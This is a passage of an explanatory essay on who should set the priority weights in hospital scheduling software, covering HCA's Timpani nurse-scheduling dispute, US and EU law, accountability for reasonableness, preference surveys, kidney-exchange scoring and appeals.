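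The Winnipeg team will spend its first year testing the software on ten years of past data and its second year testing it on new cases. More than 1,300 people there are waiting for orthopedic surgery, with a median wait of 170 days. Jay Toor, the surgeon in charge, expects the software to make room for 5% to 8% more orthopedic operations and shorten waits by up to 15%. He says an early version at a Toronto hospital raised efficiency by as much as 30%, so the new estimate is fairly cautious. But the first year will only test whether the software would have predicted demand correctly. Even perfect predictions would not show whether any extra hours should go to orthopedics or to another specialty with a longer queue, a question on which an orthopedic surgeon is not neutral.

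### The dispute over Timpani

The clearest recent conflict over priorities in hospital scheduling is about nurses' shifts. Becker's Hospital Review's *The 'immediate value' of AI at HCA* reports that HCA Healthcare, a US company with 186 hospitals, developed software called Timpani with Palantir. Timpani assigns nurses to shifts. Like an OR scheduler, it has to trade off one group's wishes against another's needs, though it does not schedule surgery or choose between patients.

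HCA Healthcare launched the nurse-scheduling software Timpani at nine sites in 2023. It now runs at nearly 80 of the company's hospitals and accounts for expected patient demand and nurses' skills and preferences, according to the American Medical Association's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care*. HCA says that a manager reviews each schedule and that making one now takes one hour a month instead of 10 to 20 hours, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules*.

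In October 2026, *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reported complaints from nurses at several sites about ignored shift preferences and about staffing. The next month, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report based partly on focus groups with nurses. It opens with a fictional nurse, whose story combines real nurses' experiences. She had asked not to work a shift but works it anyway because she can't find anyone able to override the software.

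Press coverage of the report gives more specific complaints. In El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), nurses said the software had made them work six shifts in a row. 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙* (2026), a Chinese news brief, adds that the software had ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit seriously short of staff.

HCA's account and the nurses' complaints could both be true. A manager may review the schedule before it comes out but have no authority to change it a week later. The review may also be brief. If a unit has 40 nurses who each work 12 shifts in four weeks, the manager has 480 shifts to check. A one-hour review allows 7.5 seconds per shift, compared with at least 75 seconds when the job took ten hours or more. Good software should need less checking, and a manager can concentrate on the difficult cases, but someone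 still has to notice when a nurse is scheduled for six shifts in a row.

The union National Nurses United says that Timpani moves staffing decisions from local managers to a central office in Nashville, where HCA is based. If so, the person who reviews the schedule may not be the one who set its limits. HealthTrust (2025), a purchasing company affiliated with HCA, published slides that put the assistant chief nurse executive in charge of Timpani. The slides also assign AI projects on OR throughput, the number of cases that operating rooms complete, to an OR Optimization Committee, although no project had been chosen at that point. Naming an executive shows who is responsible within the company, but it doesn't help a nurse who needs a particular day off.

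HCA lists the factors that Timpani considers but doesn't appear to have published how much weight each one gets, or whether the software must meet a nurse's request or only weighs it against other factors. A strict limit of four shifts in a row would prevent the software from scheduling six, so either HCA's version had no such limit or something else, such as a swap between nurses, led to the six shifts.

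Some of the complaints also conflict. Granting every request for leave can leave an intensive care unit short, and filling every intensive care shift can mean refusing leave. If a hospital has both problems, it most likely has too few nurses, which no set of weights can fix. The nurses' political argument is about staffing too. Nurses planning a protest in Tampa on December 2, 2026 claimed that the software was meant to cut staff and demanded that HCA end its contracts with Palantir, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026).

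The evidence on both sides is thin. The nurses' accounts are serious, but focus groups can't show how often these problems happen, and unions have a reason to publicize the worst cases. HCA's main published result is the time saved for managers, which is a real benefit but doesn't address the nurses' complaints. HCA could answer them with records it should already have, such as the share of leave requests it granted before and after Timpani.

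Three-year contracts give nurses at 17 HCA hospitals a formal say in how the company introduces new technology, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA*. Patients waiting for surgery have no union to negotiate the weights in an OR scheduler, so their protection depends mostly on the law.

### Scheduling software under US law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and some software counts as a device. In 2016, Congress added section 520(o)(1)(A) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which excludes from the definition of a device any software intended for the administrative support of a health care facility. The listed examples include "appointment schedules," billing and inventory management. Software that assigns cases to rooms and start times seems to fit this exclusion easily.

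The Act also gives the FDA no power to bring administrative software back under its control, even if the agency finds a likely risk of serious harm. The FDA does have that power over some other kinds of excluded software, such as certain tools that advise doctors.

The answer is less clear when software also estimates how urgently a patient needs surgery. Suppose a program analyzes a patient's scans and notes, predicts how fast her heart condition will get worse and recommends surgery within two weeks. Booking the room is administrative, but the prediction looks like medical advice. The FDA considers a product's functions separately, so it could regulate the prediction but not the booking. A model like the one de Jong tested at Erasmus MC is harder to classify because it uses average health loss for each condition to decide the order, and a company and its critics could disagree about whether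 that is scheduling or a treatment recommendation.

Even if the FDA did regulate scheduling software, it would mainly ask whether the product is safe and works as intended. A product could pass that test whether it treats a minute of overtime as equivalent to one minute of idle time or to three.

Anti-discrimination law is more relevant to the choice between patients. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule, 45 CFR 92.210, that prohibits hospitals receiving federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools" on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since May 2025 these hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which tools use such characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A federal court later struck down the wider rule's treatment of gender identity,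 but that decision does not affect scheduling.

The rule defines these tools as ones that support clinical decision-making, and its text doesn't mention scheduling. But the department's explanation, published with the rule, lists patient scheduling, billing and staffing among the uses that 92.210 does not cover. So the rule probably doesn't cover the Philadelphia model that predicts surgery lengths partly from race and sex, as long as the hospital uses it only to set start times. It probably doesn't cover the clinic software that Samorani and colleagues studied either, under which Black patients waited about 30% longer.

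But under the same explanation, the rule can also cover tools that allocate resources when they affect the care of individual patients. A scheduler that assigns the month's last operating slot to one of two patients both allocates a resource and affects their care. A wait of several months can affect a patient's health as much as a choice of treatment, so calling the software a scheduler shouldn't settle whether the rule applies. No court seems to have decided this question.

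A hospital still can't discriminate if its scheduler falls outside 92.210. The general ban in the same rules covers all of its health programs, as does Title VI's ban on racial discrimination. But in that case the hospital doesn't have to look for problems in advance. A patient who waits longer because of the software would have to discover this herself, and she normally sees only her own surgery date.

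### Scheduling software under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. It has no category for hospital scheduling, but three of the uses listed in its Annex III are similar.

| Annex III category | Software it could reach | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Public authorities' decisions on eligibility for essential services, including health care | A score that determines who may join a surgical waiting list | Whether a patient's place in the queue counts as eligibility |
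| Triage of emergency patients | Software that ranks emergency cases waiting for an OR | Whether triage covers patients whom doctors have already assessed |
| Allocation of tasks to workers based on behavior or personal traits, or monitoring of their performance | Software that assigns cases by surgeons' past speed, or shifts by nurses' records | Whether skills and preferences count as personal traits |

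The eligibility category would probably cover an automated version of New Zealand's points scores, because in many services patients below a threshold don't join the list. The category fits ordinary scheduling less well, because a patient who moves from week 10 to week 30 is still entitled to surgery, although the delay may harm her more than losing some smaller benefit altogether. The category also includes decisions to withdraw a service, which makes automated removals from the list hard to classify. A hospital could say that it is only correcting its records, but a patient who still needs surgery would see the removal as a withdrawal.

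The work category may cover more OR scheduling software than either health category. If software uses a surgeon's past case lengths to decide which patients she gets, it allocates work based partly on her behavior. If it calculates her utilization and recommends taking away her block, it arguably evaluates her performance. The Act may therefore protect a surgeon from the software more clearly than the patient whose operation it postpones. A tool like Timpani would also be a strong candidate for this category if a European hospital used it, because it combines nurses' skills, experience and preferences.

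Software is also high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval under EU device law. As in the US, ordinary booking software is unlikely to be a device, but software that predicts how a patient's illness will develop might be.

Two further provisions make the classification uncertain. Software on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human decision. A company could argue that scheduling software only prepares for a decision if a manager must approve its suggestions, though this argument is weaker if the manager approves nearly all of them. The exception also does not apply if the software profiles people, and predicting whether a particular patient will miss her appointment is probably profiling.

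The other difficulty is that a scheduler may not count as an AI system under the Act. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its introductory text excludes those that only follow rules written by people. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines also exclude some traditional mathematical optimization. A model trained to predict surgery lengths is clearly AI, but an optimizer that uses those predictions to minimize a weighted sum may not be. If a hospital bought the two separately, the law could cover the prediction model but not the formula used to choose between running overtime and making another patient wait. England's rule-based tool might not qualify as AI either, though the Act doesn't apply there.

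For high-risk systems, the Act requires human oversight, including the ability to override the system's output. Before using such a system on workers, employers must tell them and their representatives. A public hospital would have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using a system in any of the three categories. A patient seriously affected by a decision could ask for an explanation of the software's role and the main reasons for the decision. These duties would give patients and staff much more information than they usually get now, but they don't require anyone to publish the weights or let patients help choose them.

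The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027. Software that is high-risk because it is a medical device would have until August 2028. Under the Act's 2024 text, a private hospital that starts using a scheduler before the duties apply doesn't have to meet them unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

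## Who should set the priorities

The law does not set most of the weights in a scheduling formula, so someone at the hospital, the software company or the health department has to choose them. Each of the three has some claim to make that choice.

### Five candidates

Clinicians are the best judges of how badly a particular patient needs surgery. The surgeons, anesthesiologists and nurses on an OR committee also know how a late finish affects staff, and they have to work under the schedules they approve. But the surgeons compete with each other for the operating time the committee allocates, and a specialty with three seats will probably do better than one with none. Reindersma, van Alphen and Reckers-Droog (2026) interviewed 25 Dutch citizens for *Understanding citizens' preferences for prioritising patients*, and some didn't want to leave such choices to doctors because they expected doctors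 to favor their own patients.

Hospital managers have no patients of their own to favor. They see the whole list and the whole budget, and they can change things that a committee of surgeons must take as given, such as the number of nurses. But governments and owners judge managers by totals. Under pressure from targets, some English hospitals improperly adjusted their waiting lists, and many surgeons said they would treat patients out of clinical order.

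The public pays for surgery through taxes or premiums, and anyone may need it. *Whose health service is it anyway?*, an article in the Medical Journal of Australia, distinguishes citizens from patients. Patients' groups usually defend a particular interest, while citizens are more likely to care about fairness to others. But citizens may know little about the conditions they are ranking, and a majority can be harsh toward people it disapproves of, such as heavy drinkers.

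A government can apply one rule to every hospital, so that equally sick people don't wait much longer in one town than in another. Voters can also remove the government. However, ministers know little about particular operating rooms, and their priorities change with politics. Health New Zealand dropped its equity tools although its own reviewers had recommended keeping them under strict conditions. Private insurers have a weaker claim to set priorities than governments do because voters can't remove them.

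Software developers know how changing a weight affects a formula's results. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, argue that AI researchers should be closely involved in setting weights because they can contribute technical insight and have a responsibility to understand the consequences. That is a good reason to include developers in the discussion, but it doesn't give them the authority to decide. The people affected by a default weight didn't choose the company that set it, and the hospital may not know the default exists.

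### What hospitals can decide for themselves

Different groups can make different decisions. A hospital's choice of how many idle minutes to accept to avoid a minute of overtime mostly affects its own staff and budget. A hospital struggling to keep its nurses may reasonably give overtime more weight than a neighboring hospital does, and the people who bear the burden can take part in the negotiation.

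In a public system, at least, a hospital committee should have to justify how it orders the waiting list, because patients have equal claims to care and aren't present when the committee meets. If one hospital gives extra priority for each month waited and another gives none, a patient who loses out deserves a better reason than the committee's preference.

The two decisions overlap. The fourth patient in the earlier example got her surgery only if a minute of overtime weighed less than two idle minutes, so managers and nurses could agree on a weight for overtime that leaves her without surgery. A hospital could limit this harm with a constraint, for example that no patient can lose a surgery slot twice because of the staff's hours.

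Each hospital should probably decide with its staff how much weight to give overtime, while a public body decides which facts about a patient may affect her place on the list and roughly by how much. Clinicians would still assess each patient's need.

### Accountability for reasonableness

Even the right decision-makers will disagree about how much a month of waiting should count. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, argues that people who can't agree on principles for rationing care may still agree on a fair process. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, developed this idea with the psychiatrist James Sabin, and they first applied it to managed care in the United States, where insurers limit the treatment they pay for. Hospitals and health systems elsewhere have since adopted it. For example, *Adoption of an innovation to repair aortic aneurysms at a Canadian hospital* uses it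 to assess one hospital's decision about a new surgical technique.

The process has four conditions: publicity, relevance, appeals and enforcement. Suppose a hospital's software ranks patients by

score = need (0 to 100 points) + 2 × months waited

**Publicity** requires the hospital to publish its decision and the reasons for it. Daniels writes that "there must be no secrets where justice is involved." Besides putting "two points a month" on a website, the hospital would have to explain that ten months of waiting make up for 20 points of need, and why it considers that fair.

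**Relevance** requires reasons that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on how to meet patients' needs with limited resources. The hospital could justify two points a month by saying that everyone on the list should get surgery eventually, or that long waits do harm that the need score doesn't measure. It could not justify them by saying that they keep its waiting-time figures above the national target, even if that was the real reason.

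The appeals process must let a patient object that the hospital counted her wait from the wrong date. It must also let people challenge the weight given to waiting time, for instance if new data show that patients with arthritis get much worse after six months.

**Enforcement** means someone makes sure the hospital meets the other three conditions. For software, this includes checking that the program still gives two points a month after an update. Enforcement can be weak even in prominent institutions. In Israel, a committee advises on which new treatments the public system should cover. No statute requires it to publish its decisions or reasons, according to *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees*. A health ministry protocol sets out how the committee works, and the Supreme Court uses that protocol when hearing appeals.

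Ontario's program to shorten waiting times fell short on relevance. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* found that most of its expert panels used similar reasons, including scientific evidence, but did not try to state them explicitly or apply them consistently. The public took no part in any of the program's decisions, so there was no way to know whether people would have found the same reasons relevant.

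### Does a fair process make the weight fair?

Suppose the committee is choosing between one point a month and three. Both sides can give relevant reasons, since need and waiting both matter, and the four conditions don't determine which number is right. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, considers this a serious flaw. When decision-makers have no rule for weighing relevant reasons, they rely on intuition, and habit or pressure from powerful groups can influence the result unnoticed.

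Badano's example of such pressure is Herceptin, a cancer drug. In 2005, newspapers and patients' groups campaigned for the NHS to give it to women with early breast cancer, before regulators had assessed its safety for that use. One local health authority refused to pay for it until it was licensed. After the health secretary met its staff, the authority reversed its decision.

A defender of the framework can reply that publicity makes this harder, because no official would openly cite pressure from a minister as the reason. Badano accepts that publicity helps but thinks it isn't enough. Scheduling software may help a little, because someone who weighs need against waiting time patient by patient can favor whoever complains most, whereas with a fixed weight, every month of waiting counts the same. The pressure would then fall on the committee when it chooses the weight.

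Badano also objects that the framework allows small benefits to many people to outweigh a large benefit to one. He suggests replacing relevance with a stricter test, under which decision-makers look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. They would compare patients two at a time and usually favor whoever has the stronger individual claim. Scheduling models that protect the worst-off patient do something similar. In de Jong's simulation at Erasmus MC, such a model halved the largest individual loss but treated fewer patients, so it isn't obvious that everyone could accept it.

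In *Justice and procedure*, Annette Rid asks in what sense accountability for reasonableness makes a decision fair. The result of a fair lottery is fair whoever wins, but a criminal trial can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. Rid finds that accountability for reasonableness does not clearly fit any classic type of procedural justice and concludes that its conditions need more detail.

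The best reply to these critics is that starting with principles has already failed. Several countries set up national commissions to write principles for rationing, and Daniels cites an earlier assessment that found these principles too general and unclear to use. He expects people to develop better reasons as they deal with real cases. This is a fair defense of starting with a process, but it also means a hospital shouldn't treat its first weight as settled.

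A good process can also have bad results. The review *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* found 16 studies that evaluated how health organizations set priorities. Twelve used accountability for reasonableness, and 11 of the 16 assessed only procedure. A hospital could pass such an evaluation while one group of patients waited twice as long as another. Public trust doesn't prove fairness either. The Israeli committee has had stable public support, mainly because people see it as professional and transparent, although it only partly meets the enforcement condition.

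### Asking people for the weights

A committee that doesn't want to rely on its own intuition can ask other people. The simplest method is pairwise comparison, in which people choose between two options. For example, nurses could say whether they prefer a day with 60 minutes of overtime or one with 100 idle minutes. If they find the two equally bad, one minute of overtime is as bad as about 1.7 idle minutes (100/60).

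A discrete choice experiment varies several features at once and estimates how much each one matters. Researchers typically assume that the chance of choosing patient A over patient B depends on the difference between their total values:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(value of B − value of A))

They then estimate the weights that best explain people's choices. Suppose each month waited adds 0.06 to a patient's value and each point of improvement in quality of life adds 0.03. A month of waiting is then worth two points of improvement. If one of two otherwise identical patients has waited six months longer, the model predicts that 59% of people will choose her.

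Reckers-Droog, van Alphen and colleagues (2025), in *Societal preferences for prioritizing patients suffering from breast cancer*, used this method to study scarce surgery in the Netherlands. They asked 1,046 members of the public to make 14 choices each between patients with breast cancer, deafness or knee arthrosis (wear of the joint). The patients also differed in age, time waited, and quality of life before and after surgery. People tended to put breast cancer first. They also favored patients who were worse off before surgery, would gain more from it or had waited longer. They gave older patients lower priority, except for deafness. Respondents differed mainly in how strongly they held these preferences. Most people would therefore agree that the software should give points for waiting, but they would disagree about how many, and a survey average would not show this.

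The interviews by Reindersma and colleagues give reasons to be careful with such averages. The researchers asked the 25 citizens to think aloud while making similar choices, partly to help design the larger survey. They told them that surgery would not change how long patients lived, but some people ignored this because they didn't believe it of breast cancer. About a third chose the breast cancer patient every time, so a weight based on their answers would partly measure fear of cancer.

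The interviews also cast doubt on formulas that add the same number of points, such as two, for every month a patient waits. People generally found a three-month wait acceptable, and some described a point after which waiting became intolerable. Others argued that a patient who had already waited 18 months could wait a little longer, since her case evidently wasn't urgent.

Dutch researchers have built a decision model for hospitals that, like de Jong's, is designed to minimize the health lost across the population. But when the citizens in the interviews tried to maximize health, they thought about the gain to the individual patient, and they also gave weight to those who were worst off. Reindersma and colleagues recommend that citizens' views inform clinical decision-support models. This would be an improvement, but their own study shows how limited such participation can be. The citizens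 answered questions but had no part in designing the research, and nobody in the sample had a low level of education.

In a citizens' jury, a dozen or more members of the public hear from experts, question them, discuss the evidence and make recommendations. Two Australian juries on access to weight-loss surgery agreed on the main criteria, such as related illnesses and commitment to a healthier lifestyle, but ranked them differently. A health service that holds only one jury could mistake the jury's views, or those of the experts it heard, for the public's.

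Coventry and Warwickshire, whose hospital group built the HEARTT tool for ranking patients, consulted the public in a format between a jury and a survey. Ipsos' *Prioritising the elective care waiting list in Coventry and Warwickshire* reports that about 50 local people spent 12 hours over two weeks discussing which factors should count besides clinical condition and time waited. This is much closer to shared control than a questionnaire, because people could debate the system's purpose as well as its weights.

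### From public judgments to kidney transplants

Freedman and colleagues went further by putting public judgments into an algorithm and simulating who would gain and lose. They studied kidney exchange, in which patients whose willing donors don't match them trade donors with each other. Software looks for the set of trades that produces the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the choice between them depends on technical details of the program. So even software without priority weights can determine which of two patients gets a kidney, for no medical or moral reason.

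The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age had the most support, with 80 people for considering it and 10 against, although the researchers had used it as an example in the question. Health-related behavior, such as diet and drug use, came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9).

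The researchers combined these three characteristics to create eight imaginary patients. Another 289 people then saw all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other major health problems | How often chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
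| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches:

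P(A over B) = score of A / (score of A + score of B)

For the first two patients in the table, this gives 1 / 1.236, so we would expect about 81% of people to prefer the first. Nearly everyone may prefer one patient while thinking the difference between the two is small, so this result doesn't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important.

The survey had not asked people to choose between different numbers of patients, such as two of one type or three of another, so the researchers used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach that number.

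They ran a five-year simulation of daily matching 20 times. About 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores, but the scores changed which patients did. Each type of patient had roughly the same chance when the scores weren't used. Using them raised the chances of the top three types in the table and lowered those of the bottom three, so the top type found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom type.

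Almost all of this effect fell on patients who were already hard to match, because they had type O blood or their donors had type AB. An elderly heavy drinker with type O blood therefore lost a lot, while one with an easily matched blood type lost almost nothing. The survey respondents could not have known this, which is a good reason to simulate the effects of a set of weights before adopting it.

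The size of the scores had little effect on the results, even when the researchers replaced them with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. This is reassuring for kidney exchange, but it doesn't apply to a waiting list where points for need are weighed directly against points for time.

Freedman and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and don't recommend using their scores. They say a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff, and should give whoever makes the judgments access to expert advice. The respondents were 37 years old on average, and all three types of patient who lost out were 70. The survey recorded people's choices but not their reasons. Some may have chosen against the heavy drinkers because they expected the transplant to fail, and others because they thought the drinkers deserved it less. Only the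 first reason clearly passes the relevance condition, but the score combines both. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), used the same survey data to account for differences between people's preferences, which a single score for each patient averages out.

### Testing the weights before using them

Most people find it easier to judge a schedule than a weight. When Tsang and colleagues ran their formula with the higher profit per case, the New York hospital staff working with them preferred a less crowded day than the one it produced. A hospital could therefore show its committee several schedules from the efficient frontier, with the overtime, idle time and patients' waits that each involves. A vendor choosing which schedules to show could make its favorite look moderate by placing it between two extremes, so the committee should be able to ask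 for others.

The committee should also see how the results change with the weights. Suppose four patients are competing for two places under the scoring formula above. The two highest scores in each column are in bold.

| Patient | Need | Months waited | Score at 1 point a month | Score at 2 points | Score at 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 1 | **71** | **72** | 73 |
| B | 62 | 3 | **65** | 68 | 71 |
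| C | 50 | 12 | 62 | **74** | **86** |
| D | 40 | 15 | 55 | 70 | **85** |

With any weight between about 1.3 and 2.1 points, A and C get the places, so members who favor 1.5 and members who favor 2 don't need to settle their disagreement for these four patients. If the committee is considering 3, it should first discuss whether D should have surgery before A, whose need is much greater.

After the software goes into use, the hospital should keep reporting waits by group, because a formula that looks fair when waits are short may look much worse when they grow. *Waiting Time Prioritisation for Public and Private Providers*, a study of hip replacements, found that before the pandemic, patients in the most deprived fifth of areas waited at most four days longer for admission than patients in the least deprived fifth. In the first COVID-19 year, the gap was 20 days. Its reports should also count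 patients who left the list without surgery.

A log of overrides helps to distinguish a badly set weight from misuse of overrides. Each entry should record who moved a patient, in which direction and why. If surgeons from every specialty keep moving the same kind of patient up, the formula is probably missing something. If one surgeon's patients account for most of the moves, someone should ask that surgeon why. But if staff expect a reprimand for each override, they will stop correcting the software's mistakes or write "clinical reasons" every time.

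### Publishing weights without inviting gaming

The main practical objection to publishing weights is that people will exploit them. If each month of waiting adds two points, a surgeon who adds ten points to a patient's need score moves her up as far as five months of waiting would. If the score depended on patients' own answers, they could also raise it by overstating their symptoms. The hip replacement study warns that this might happen, and some of the Dutch citizens had the same worry.

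Keeping the formula secret does little to stop surgeons from manipulating scores. Those who fill in the form every week will work out which answers raise the score, and some surgeons in New Zealand chose a score to match a decision they had already made. Patients and their family doctors would find the formula much harder to work out, so secrecy mostly helps insiders and prevents everyone else from noticing when the insiders' patients do unusually well.

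A better defense is to publish the formula and check its inputs. The hospital can count the wait from the date of the original referral, which neither the patient nor the surgeon can easily change. To check the need scores, a second clinician could rescore a random sample of patients without seeing the first score. The hospital can keep secret which patients are being rescored, since nobody needs to know that to judge whether the weights are fair.

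The hospital could also reduce the reward for exaggeration by giving more points for waiting, which is easier to verify. At three points a month, ten extra points of need would equal only a little over three months of waiting. But then patients with real, urgent needs would also lose priority, as A does in the table. It may be better to accept some exaggeration so that the sickest patients come first.

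### A way to appeal

A patient can't appeal a decision she doesn't know about. The hospital could send each patient on the waiting list a short letter with her need score, the date her wait began, the points she gets for each month and a rough date for surgery. The people Reindersma and colleagues interviewed similarly wanted doctors to explain delays clearly, be honest about priorities and make promises that the hospital keeps.

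A clerk can settle some appeals by correcting a date. Others need a clinician who did not set the original score. That clinician has to decide quickly, because an answer after four months is useless to a patient whose condition is getting worse. An appeal against the scoring weight should go to the body that chose it, since an exception for one patient would leave the problem in place for everyone else.

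Appeals can also create unfairness, because every patient who moves up pushes others back, and confident, well-educated patients are more likely to appeal. The hospital should therefore let family doctors and nurses appeal for patients who won't do it themselves, and publish who appeals and who succeeds. When an appeal reveals an error that probably affected other patients, the hospital should look for them and correct their places too.
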